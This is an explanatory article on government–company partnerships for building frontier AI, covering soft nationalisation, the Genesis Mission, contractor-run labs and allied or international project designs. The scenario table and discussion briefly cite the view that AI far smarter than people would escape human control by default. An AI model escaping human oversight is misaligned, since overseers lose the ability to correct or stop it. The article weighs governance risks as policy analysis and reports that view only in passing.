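# Public-private partnerships to build frontier AI, and how they can come under government control

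## What a public-private AI project is, and what counts as government control

A public-private partnership in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting arrangement in which a government and one or more companies share the costs, risks, decisions or benefits of building AI systems. A ministry that only buys chatbot licences is a customer, but it becomes a partner if it also supplies land and electricity for a data centre, tests the resulting models and has a say in who may use them. The partnerships with the highest stakes concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several companies that build these systems openly aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A government can join such a project as one of several partners and end up controlling it, sometimes without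 buying any shares.

### Who builds frontier AI

Companies build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, lists 95 from 2025. Companies working alone made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier" because it also includes models chosen for their historical interest or for how often researchers cite them, so the group at the frontier is smaller than these counts suggest.

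The main reason is cost. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the private share of the world's AI computing capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by a factor of 2.7. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Spending is still rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion.

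For comparison, the atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon programme each took about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years, a figure from Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The four companies' plans come to more than 2% of it. (The comparison is rough. The companies also build abroad, and Amazon's total includes warehouses.)

Earlier strategic technologies mostly started in the public sector. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that public research, funding and purchasing shaped nuclear physics, space flight, personal computing and the internet, whereas private firms drove most of the previous decade's progress in AI. Frontier AI also differs from the ordinary defence industry, where the government is the final customer of a few large firms. Frontier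 AI companies sell mostly to other private companies, as Vivek Chilukuri of the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) pointed out, so the government starts without a dominant buyer's leverage.

### What each side wants from the other

Governments want AI systems for intelligence work, cyber defence and the armed forces. President Biden told the security agencies in a memorandum to adopt new systems soon after companies develop them. Sullivan, who presented the memorandum, worried that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage to a rival that put its own to use faster. Governments also want a lead over other states, mainly China in the case of the United States, and they want to protect the technology from theft. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying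 to train it.

The companies' list is more practical. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, names chips, power, permits, government purchases and access to foreign markets. Sullivan spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts to the American grid within a few years, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies need government permits to build power stations, and they cannot easily defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the current path, state spies will get hold of advanced models before companies have defences strong enough to stop them. To help with this, the 2024 memorandum told officials to pass cybersecurity and counter-intelligence information to AI developers.

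In frontier AI, unusually, the companies have so far raised most of the capital themselves. In many other partnerships, a private firm seeks out the state because the state can pay. Sullivan counted it a benefit that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training frontier AI. The state mainly contributes by granting permission, providing protection and acting as a customer.

### Ownership, decisions and income

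"Control" is used loosely for several kinds of claims on a project. *Ownership rights* are claims to its assets, such as shares, data centres and model weights. *Decision rights* are claims to decide what the project does, including which models to train, whom to serve, when to release a model and when to stop. *Income rights* are claims to its earnings. The owner of a corner shop usually has all of these rights. In large companies they are often split between different parties, and two invented cases show how far this can go.

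Alder AI is worth $200 billion and gives the state a tenth of its shares, all of them non-voting. The treasury now holds $20 billion in shares and collects a tenth of every dividend. When Alder's directors decide to release a model that the defence ministry would rather keep secret, the ministry can only ask them not to.

Private investors own all of Birch AI and receive all of its profit. But a government office makes every important decision, because Birch's licence requires the office to approve every budget, large training run, release and customer, and lets it dismiss the chief executive.

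A government can sell shares in a company and still control it. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2004) examined 141 companies in developed economies whose governments had sold shares to the public before the end of 1996. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of them. Some governments had kept large blocks of shares. Others used dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than others, or pyramids, in which the state controls one company that controls another. Others held a *golden share*, which carries special powers such as a veto over takeovers.

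In 1996, for example, German public authorities directly held 1.77% of Lufthansa. Bortolotti and Faccio also traced the stakes held indirectly through the post office's bank, the railway, a state development bank and a holding company. They counted each chain of ownership as the smallest stake in it, added up the chains, and got 50.70% of the votes.

The study defines state control broadly. For Lufthansa, it adds together the stakes of the federal government and two German states as if they were one shareholder. Its 62.4% figure also includes firms where the government's only power was a golden share, which may give it little say except over a takeover. The firms had once been state-owned, so governments could write these powers into the terms of sale. AI companies start out private, so a government has to negotiate for such powers or legislate them. Still, the study establishes the narrower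 point that the size of a shareholding is a poor guide to who makes a firm's decisions.

One of these rights can affect how a government uses another, even when the law keeps them separate. In 2026, when OpenAI offered the US government a stake, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release.

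### From regulation to nationalisation

Government involvement ranges from ordinary regulation to full nationalisation. Ordinary regulation sets general rules on safety, privacy or competition, and each company picks its own projects within them. Full nationalisation transfers a company or its main assets to the state, with or without payment.

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke gave the name *soft nationalisation* to growing government control of AI companies through many policy measures, without full ownership. They were responding to a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government would gather all frontier AI research into one state project modelled on the atomic bomb programme. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely. Several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI work is hard to separate from the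 rest of their business. A takeover would also end the competition that American officials credit for the country's lead. Most importantly, officials could probably get what they need for national security through less drastic measures, and would keep a full takeover as a last resort.

Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen sets of measures for government control, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, can begin with data on a company's operations, then add inspections, and end with officials stationed permanently inside the laboratory. Limits on development can start with a duty to report large training runs, then move to prior approval, a licence, and finally a ban. Government shareholding can range from a minority stake to a golden share, a majority stake, and a complete buyout. A government would combine measures from different sets as its worries grew, so there would be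 no clear date on which regulation became nationalisation.

That vagueness is the concept's main weakness. One of the thirteen sets has a one-off contract at its mild end, which few people would call nationalisation of any kind. Cheng and Katzke concede that the name fits poorly when a government only monitors. Later writers have broadened the idea further. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and security vetoes as the beginnings of nationalisation, a standard that would also cover much of farming and banking, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

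Counting the government's decision rights gives a sharper measure of its control, and the Cairo Review orders its steps toward nationalisation roughly this way. Washington first gains visibility through reports and model tests. Visibility is not itself a decision right, but it comes first because officials cannot forbid a training run they have not heard about. Next is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over certain training runs or releases. The third step is operational integration, through classified versions of models, dependence on defence contracts and state-directed allocation of chips and power. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps disappoint the government, or after a crisis. In mid-2026, the Cairo Review judged that the United States was well into soft nationalisation but not close to formal nationalisation. It saw that year's dispute between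 Anthropic and the Department of War over military uses of the company's models as a fight about who decides, with ownership hardly in question.

Full nationalisation has advocates, and not all of them argue from national security. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that if investors abandon the companies and they go bankrupt, the state should take them over and run them as national laboratories under democratic control.

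### Drift and centralisation

*Drift* is a gradual shift of decision rights from the companies to the government, beyond what the partners first agreed. *Centralisation* is the merging or closing of rival projects until only one or very few remain. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as one change.

Suppose five competing laboratories keep their owners, staff and products, but a voluntary testing scheme they all joined gradually becomes a requirement to get an official's approval before releasing a model. This is drift, even though there are still five projects. If instead two of the laboratories merge, a third buys the fourth and the fifth runs out of money, only two projects remain, but officials have no more say over them than before.

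Barnett and Scher also distinguish government control from the merging of projects. They write that a government taking control might merge all domestic frontier development, back one favoured company, "or something else", and they leave open whether a state programme would contain one project or several. A government might want to merge projects, they say, because pooled resources could speed up the work and lengthen the country's lead. They add that a government wishing to slow AI down would also benefit from a merger, since it would have fewer developers to deal with.

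### How a partnership might become a state project

Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They list some 400 research questions, including one about a project that starts as a partnership: "how and why might it transition to being a fully nationalized project?" They do not answer it, but they give an example in which the partners might set out to keep an American lead in AI, and the government might later decide that it wants a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

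The two aims in the example call for different decision rights. Several private companies can keep a country ahead while competing with each other and selling to the whole world, and the government only has to support them and guard against theft. To gain a decisive advantage, as Barnett and Scher describe it, the state would use AI to automate AI research, build systems far beyond human ability, and then shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries into an American-led order. A government with that plan has reason to withhold models from sale, claim the chips for its own work and keep the results secret. Company directors would normally make those decisions, and might well make them differently.

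A change of aim does not by itself put the government in control. Barnett and Scher also describe a future in which the United States gains a decisive advantage while private companies remain largely in charge. Whether the government then takes over presumably depends on how much the companies cooperate.

They consider the problem in four scenarios for the coming years and rate each scenario on four dangers: people losing control of AI, misuse by malicious or careless actors, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a global dictatorship.

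| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the joint means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government takes control of development and races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Company leaders stay in charge and the government intervenes little | High | High | Mid | Mid |
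| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher reject the national project, light-touch government and the threat of sabotage as "reckless and dangerous", and favour the off switch. Their ratings are judgements, and rely on the belief that AI much smarter than people will escape human control by default. A reader who doubts this can ignore the loss-of-control column. In the other columns, moving from light-touch government to a national project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people have the dangerous models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in from mid to high.

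They also think light-touch government cannot last, because no state will stand back once private companies build systems that affect its security. In May 2025 they could still describe the light-touch scenario as similar to the world at the time. A year later, the Cairo Review reported that several AI executives believed the government expected early access to their advanced models and consultation around every major launch, even if no law required it.

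## Designs for a joint project: who pays, who owns and who decides

Officials and companies that want to turn informal habits like these into an agreement can choose from several designs. The designs differ in who supplies the money, chips, staff and sites, who holds the weights, who can stop a training run and who can leave. They range from a simple purchase contract to an alliance of governments that would eventually do nearly all the frontier training in its member countries.

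### The government as customer

In the simplest arrangement, the government pays a fee and the company supplies everything else. The company buys the chips, builds the data centres, employs the researchers and keeps the weights on its own machines. Only the company can stop a training run. Either side can leave when the contract ends.

A buyer can still influence what the company builds, mostly in proportion to its share of sales. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from ministries can refuse a request it dislikes and lose little. If it earns 40% from them, and has borrowed to build data centres because it expects them to renew their contracts, it may comply with even an informal request. Governments can also make an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy something that does not exist yet, such as the next generation of chips, so that the seller can safely invest in making it.

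The customer does not control the product, though. A company can change or retire a model, which is a nuisance for an office but a serious problem for a laboratory that has spent a year checking the model's results. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists what a national laboratory may need: to run a model on its own machines, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field, and not depend permanently on a supplier's connection. An ordinary subscription offers none of this, but *open-weight* models do, because anyone may download their weights. In May 2026 the start-up Reflection AI agreed to supply such models to the US national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). A laboratory with its own copy can keep using it even if the supplier goes out of business, but has no say over the supplier's next model.

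### The Genesis Mission

The Reflection deal is part of the Genesis Mission, an American programme for using AI in scientific research. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's 17 national laboratories, runs the programme. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. So far, Genesis is more modest than the government attempt to build AGI that this comparison suggests.

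The laboratories contribute supercomputers, staff, research sites and decades of scientific data, while the companies contribute models, cloud computing and engineers. Under the order, the Secretary of Energy combines these into one secure platform and sets priorities, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

In March 2026 DOE invited research teams to compete for $293 million, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). It received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 278 on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies take part much more often as partners than as leaders, and make up 157 of the 342 participating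 institutions. The largest project receives $60 million over three years to help build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October a further round awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, which helped bring the total number of projects to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The announced totals are bigger. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, for work as varied as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and parts for nuclear weapons. Even so, $5 billion is about 0.7% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

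It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, found that several of the early sums predated the programme and concluded that the Department of Energy (DOE) was relabelling its existing budget. One of the department's own announcements, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, partly supports this conclusion. It credits early spending on the platform to a tax law that Congress passed in July 2025, months before the order. According to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

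Companies contribute mostly in kind. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. By October technology companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had put in $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Among the earlier pledges, Microsoft offered $40 million in computing credits and $20 million in engineering help, and IBM offered $50 million of access to quantum computers, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). These figures are hard to compare with cash, because a $10 million credit can cost a company much less than $10 million to provide if its machines would otherwise be idle.

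On the available evidence, Genesis does not train frontier models. *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy (DOE), describes AI agents that the laboratories build on top of the best models from American industry. The laboratories tune those models for their own purposes and train specialised ones for fields such as chemistry and materials science. The closest they have to a general model of their own is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with the start-up Arcee and plans to release with open weights (Department of Energy, 2026). It will learn to do scientific computing jobs such as updating old code and running long simulations. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, so this is a serious effort, but it is meant to give the laboratories a model they can keep, and the plan does not call for overtaking OpenAI or Google.

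The administration's use of the term "Super Intelligence" can mislead. In the second half of 2026 it began using the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* places Genesis at the centre of a race for Super Intelligence, but the "Super Intelligence" projects in DOE's October awards include enzyme design and maps of underground heat reservoirs.

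So the companies keep the weights of their frontier models and decide what to train next. DOE can stop work on its own supercomputers, but the order gives it no power over a training run in a company's data centre. DOE can also drop research projects, and it reserved the right to withdraw any of the July selections for any reason during contract negotiations. According to Huxiu, the first phase lasts nine months, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the next one.

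The government could gain more control through the order's terms for outside partners. The secretary writes the standard agreements, the rules on who may use the data, the vetting procedures, and the policy on who owns inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs. Today a company that dislikes the terms can leave and lose little. But if federal scientific data became essential for training the best models, the company would have to accept whatever terms the secretary wrote next.

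Congress also has power over Genesis, because the order depends on money that Congress appropriates. Gil said in June that the programme needed more research funding and a bipartisan law to outlast changes in politics, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He was still asking for the funding in November, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

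### Government plants run by contractors

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories in Genesis already operate under a closer partnership. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and pays the running costs, while a contractor hires the staff and manages the work for a fee. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory for DOE on these terms, according to the laboratory.

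The nuclear weapons laboratories show that the arrangement can last for decades. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. AT&T, the telephone company, ran the Sandia laboratory from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. When one of these contracts changes hands, most of the scientists stay on under the new management company.

For frontier AI, the government would build the data centre and buy the chips, and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would train models there. The government would hold the weights and could order the company to stop a training run. It could end the contract early, because federal contracts of this type normally let the government terminate for its own convenience. The company could leave when its term ended, but the machines, the weights and probably much of the team would stay.

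Even without terminating the contract, the government can gain more control while it runs. DOE's laboratory contracts list departmental directives that the contractor must follow, and the department can add to the list on its own authority. A company might agree to run a training centre under rules on accounting and workplace safety, and two years later a new directive could require approval for each large experiment.

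However, the government may have less control in practice than on paper, because the people who know how to train the model work for the contractor, and an official who wants to overrule them needs advice from someone equally expert. It may also be hard to get a company to take the contract. The weapons laboratories began as government projects with one customer, whereas a frontier AI company already has its own models, trade secrets and millions of paying users, and would have little reason to exchange that income for a management fee. It might run one government plant alongside its commercial business, but then the government would control the plant and not the company.

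### An international body with weighted votes

One government is in charge of a contractor-run plant. Several governments could instead share ownership and vote according to their stakes, as they did in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

A small group of countries led by the United States founded Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, started with 61% of the shares and managed the satellites. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any member's vote at 40%, however large its share.

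Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. (Taiwan could join later. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part.)

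Members would pay in proportion to their shares. The United States would get 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that agree to stop their own frontier training 10%. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which somewhat resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for open global investment. Only countries would vote. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its data centres would be in the United States.

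Most questions would be decided by a simple majority, so Washington could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's examples of major decisions are the aims and values that developers give a model, the deployment of models and the release of weights. Starting a training run is not among them. If that counts as routine, the other founders could not block a run by voting.

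They would have physical safeguards instead. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Forethought proposes both measures in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project creates AGI. The switches look like a stronger safeguard than the votes, provided they work under attack and the host government has not secretly disabled them.

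The voting rules need careful drafting. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes, the same as its share of the equity, but companies' shares carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only the shares that countries hold, the American share of the votes would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The requirement for the founders' separate approval would then be the only voting rule that could stop the United States from making a major decision alone.

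Members agree to do no frontier training outside the project, and countries that refuse to stop such training lose access to AI-related trade. A member that left to build its own model would presumably lose that access too.

Intelsat's later history is less encouraging than its founding. It began with something close to a monopoly, and members had to consult it before supporting a rival international system that might damage its business. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate systems were in the American national interest, and private competitors soon appeared. They complained that Intelsat, as an organisation of governments, had legal privileges they lacked. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatised. In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company based in Bermuda, leaving a small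 intergovernmental body to protect connections for poorer countries. Private-equity firms bought the company in 2005, it filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and its competitor SES bought it in 2025.

The cap on votes did little to protect the other members from this pressure, because the United States applied it through its own market. American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the United States would have at least as much leverage over an Intelsat for AGI. It could use that leverage to take over a project as well as to privatise one.

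### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a US-led allied public-private partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). This design gives the other members less formal power. The allies would include Britain and other European countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies would include chip firms such as Nvidia, the Dutch equipment maker ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, and AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of his precedents is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs with the United States.

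Governments, technology companies and large investors would pay. The companies would supply most of the staff and know-how. The main cluster would probably be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. Washington would also find land, permits and electricity. Belfield lays out five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project, its site and its funding. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers will already have taken the current one.
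2. The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. People in member countries use the model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies receive its weights under supervision.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners pay for the next generation of chips, a larger cluster and another model. They face this decision again every one to two years, so nobody has to commit the full sum at the start.
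4. The project absorbs the remaining private and national frontier projects.
5. The project makes agreements with adversaries. China stays outside, but it might receive some information about training runs, and inspectors might visit.

Access to advanced chips would be the incentive to join, so governments would not have to ban private frontier training. Belfield suggests that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to assemble large numbers of these chips. A separate international agreement would deny them to countries without approved regulation, and membership of that agreement might be a condition for joining the partnership. In the fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period.

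Belfield considers voting systems like those of the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund, but expects the US government to reject them because it could be outvoted or the vote could deadlock. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and that allies and companies would be "notified or consulted". They could set terms before joining, object afterwards, and withdraw. This implies that an ally, unlike the US government, could not stop a training run. Belfield does describe a technical way to give every party a veto, using chips that could not start a large run until all parties had approved it cryptographically. But he discusses this as part of the separate chip agreement, not the partnership.

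### Testing the ranking

To show why the alliance is worth the trouble, Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
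| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are his own judgement. He notes that the field has no consensus on them, and says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. If each first place scores one point, each second two and each third three, a lower total is better. The allied project gets 10 points and the other two get 16 each. The sum is crude, because ranks do not show the size of a difference and "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" overlap heavily. If those two rows are merged, the allied project is still well ahead, with 9 points against 13 for a national project and 14 for a private one.

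A project has to start before its safety and legitimacy can protect anyone, so ranking last on feasibility could outweigh ranking first in every row above it. Cost-sharing, Belfield's first argument for bringing in partners, has also lost some force. In 2024 he wrote that clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would require companies to risk their survival, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state. By 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were together planning investments on roughly that scale without allied governments' help.

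The reasoning behind the allied project's first-place rankings has a deeper problem. Belfield expects the project to be safer and less prone to misuse partly because it has several decision-makers, but a few pages later he expects it to have only one. If Washington makes the decisions and only informs its allies, they can restrain it mainly by threatening to leave.

That threat gives the allies some bargaining power, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that the United States cannot yet replace. The project needs new chips every year or two, so the allies regain that power with each generation. But Belfield himself doubts how far they could use it. He calls an allied project without the United States a second-best option, and points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American defence. The allies would also lose bargaining power if the United States learned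 to make the best chips at home.

The peacefulness ranking is more convincing, because it depends less on votes. Belfield argues that a rival state would fear a surprise attack less if the project's leaders could not easily prepare one without the allies and companies finding out. Informing the partners may be enough for that. It is harder to see how consulting Ottawa or Tokyo would help prevent misuse at home, such as a government using AI to monitor or manipulate its own voters.

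Belfield's misuse row ranks the national project last, which appears to contradict Barnett and Scher, who expect a national project to reduce misuse. The two sources mostly differ in how they define misuse. Barnett and Scher mean misuse by malicious or careless people who get hold of a dangerous model, while Belfield means misuse by whoever runs the project. A state project can plausibly lower the first risk and raise the second.

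Forethought's comparison offers a second opinion. It sets an international project, with real votes for its members, against three alternatives:

| Alternative | In favour of an international project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| US government alone | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate, is likelier to share benefits, and may have a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could cause delay or dangerous mistakes, and more people who could leak secrets |
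| Regulated private companies | Likelier to be a monopoly, which reduces racing, and better protected against theft | Power in fewer hands, with more room for abuse and less innovation |
| UN-led project | More feasible, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, and less risk of deadlock | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

Forethought tentatively prefers the international project. Its conclusion is close to Belfield's, but it states the project's purpose more bluntly. It thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on building AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Belfield's plan would create the monopoly in its fourth phase, but its limits on the leading country are much weaker than Forethought's. Belfield's plan includes neither shutdown switches nor divided model weights.

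### Does the fourth phase create a monopoly?

Belfield accepts that merging the remaining projects into the joint one would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He argues that rising costs had already left frontier training to a handful of companies, and that the extra concentration might be worth accepting in return for better security and less racing. He also wants strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

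A single project that did all the frontier training in the allied countries would be a monopoly, because nobody else there could train a model of the largest size without its agreement. Companies could still train smaller models, adapt the project's models and sell services. They could also buy the project's older chips once it had moved to a newer generation, so competitors might follow one or two years behind.

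Merging four projects into one would also remove checks on government officials. When four companies train frontier models, an official who wants a dangerous model built, or a safe one withheld, has to persuade or compel each of them, and staff who object can move to a competitor. After the merger, a decision by the project's main decision-maker applies to all frontier training in the alliance. Belfield expects Washington to have that role from the beginning. If so, centralisation alone would extend American control from one of several projects to all frontier training in the alliance, even if power within the project never shifted.

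The merger would also weaken the allies' main protection in Belfield's design, which is the right to leave. During the pilot, an ally that withdrew could support a European or Japanese competitor, or buy from an American company outside the project. After the fourth phase there would be no such competitor, and the newest chips would be reserved, making it hard to start one.

All this assumes that the best models will keep needing huge numbers of the newest chips. Belfield states this assumption and says that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for his plan. They would also weaken the monopoly, since companies could compete using older hardware. The partnership could then keep its position only through a ban on outside training, which Belfield wants to avoid and Forethought includes from the start.

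### The designs and the three kinds of rights

The table compares the designs by who has the rights to own, decide and earn. None of them requires the government to buy shares in an AI company.

| Design | Who owns | Who decides | Who earns | Clause through which control could shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government as customer | The company | The company; the buyer decides only whether to renew | The company | Promises of special versions or priority service, once the government is a large share of sales |
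| Genesis Mission | DOE owns the laboratories and their machines; companies own their frontier models | DOE on its own platform; companies everywhere else | Companies keep their sales; DOE policy governs joint inventions | The energy secretary's power to write the terms on data, vetting and inventions |
| Contractor-run plant | The government | The government, through directives; the contractor manages daily work | The contractor receives a fee | The directives clause, which lets the department add requirements during the contract |
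| Forethought's international project | Member countries and other shareholders | Washington on routine matters; two-thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | Shareholders, including non-members in good standing | The definition of a "major" decision, and the rule for counting votes |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The partners, on terms they agree before joining | Washington, after informing or consulting the others | Companies and allies, on the agreed terms | The preferential, and later exclusive, sale of the newest chips to the project |

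## Why a government partner tightens its hold

A clause that lets a government take more control has no effect until officials want to use it. Barnett and Scher asked how a partnership might become a nationalised project but left the question open. Research on mining, oil and wartime government offers part of an answer. The partners cannot write rules for capabilities that nobody has seen, and the company spends money it cannot get back. A crisis may then give the state new powers, and the government's aims may change as the technology becomes more useful in war. Other pressures hold a government back, though some weaken when officials are in a hurry.

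### Gaps in the contract

The partners in an AI project sign their contract before they know what the model will be able to do. They can agree on a price, a delivery date and a list of forbidden uses, but they will find it much harder to settle in advance what happens if the model turns out to be very good at finding unknown flaws in other people's software. Economists call such a contract *incomplete*. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters largely because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out.

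A company owns its frontier model, so at first it makes the decisions about the model. Each unexpected capability gives officials a reason to ask for the right to make another of these decisions. An ordinary customer who dislikes a company's decision has to pay for a new contract clause or go elsewhere, but a government can also threaten the company or change the law.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War only partly fits this account. Anthropic's models were already running in classified systems. The company accepted lawful national-security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review. In February the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some industrial production, to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then designated the company a supply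 chain risk, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by the blogger jhallard. The terms did cover the disputed uses, but the two sides disagreed about who could change them once the model had become valuable to the armed forces.

Gaps in an agreement can also hurt governments. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that has promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment. But OpenBrain has defined deployment as release to outsiders, and it keeps its best models for its own research, so in May 2027 the British still don't know about them. The White House doesn't give close allies limited access to one until August. A government in this position will probably want a broader right of access next time.

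### Money already spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the *obsolescing bargain* between foreign investors and their host governments. A mining company that has not yet invested can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. The government now knows that the ore is there, and local people learn to run the equipment, so the government can raise taxes, demand shares or take the whole mine.

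Suppose a mine brings in $150 million a year after running costs, and investors need $100 million of that to justify building it. Before construction, the government can ask for at most $50 million a year. Once the mine is built, it can ask for almost the full $150 million, because the owners have already spent the construction money and would rather keep operating for a small profit than close.

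Later research supports the idea for raw materials but much less for industries with fast-changing technology. In a 2011 paper on nationalisations of oil companies between 1960 and 2006, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin reported that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of American manufacturers in developing countries did not find the built-in loss of bargaining power that Vernon had seen in mining. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology still has something the government wants.

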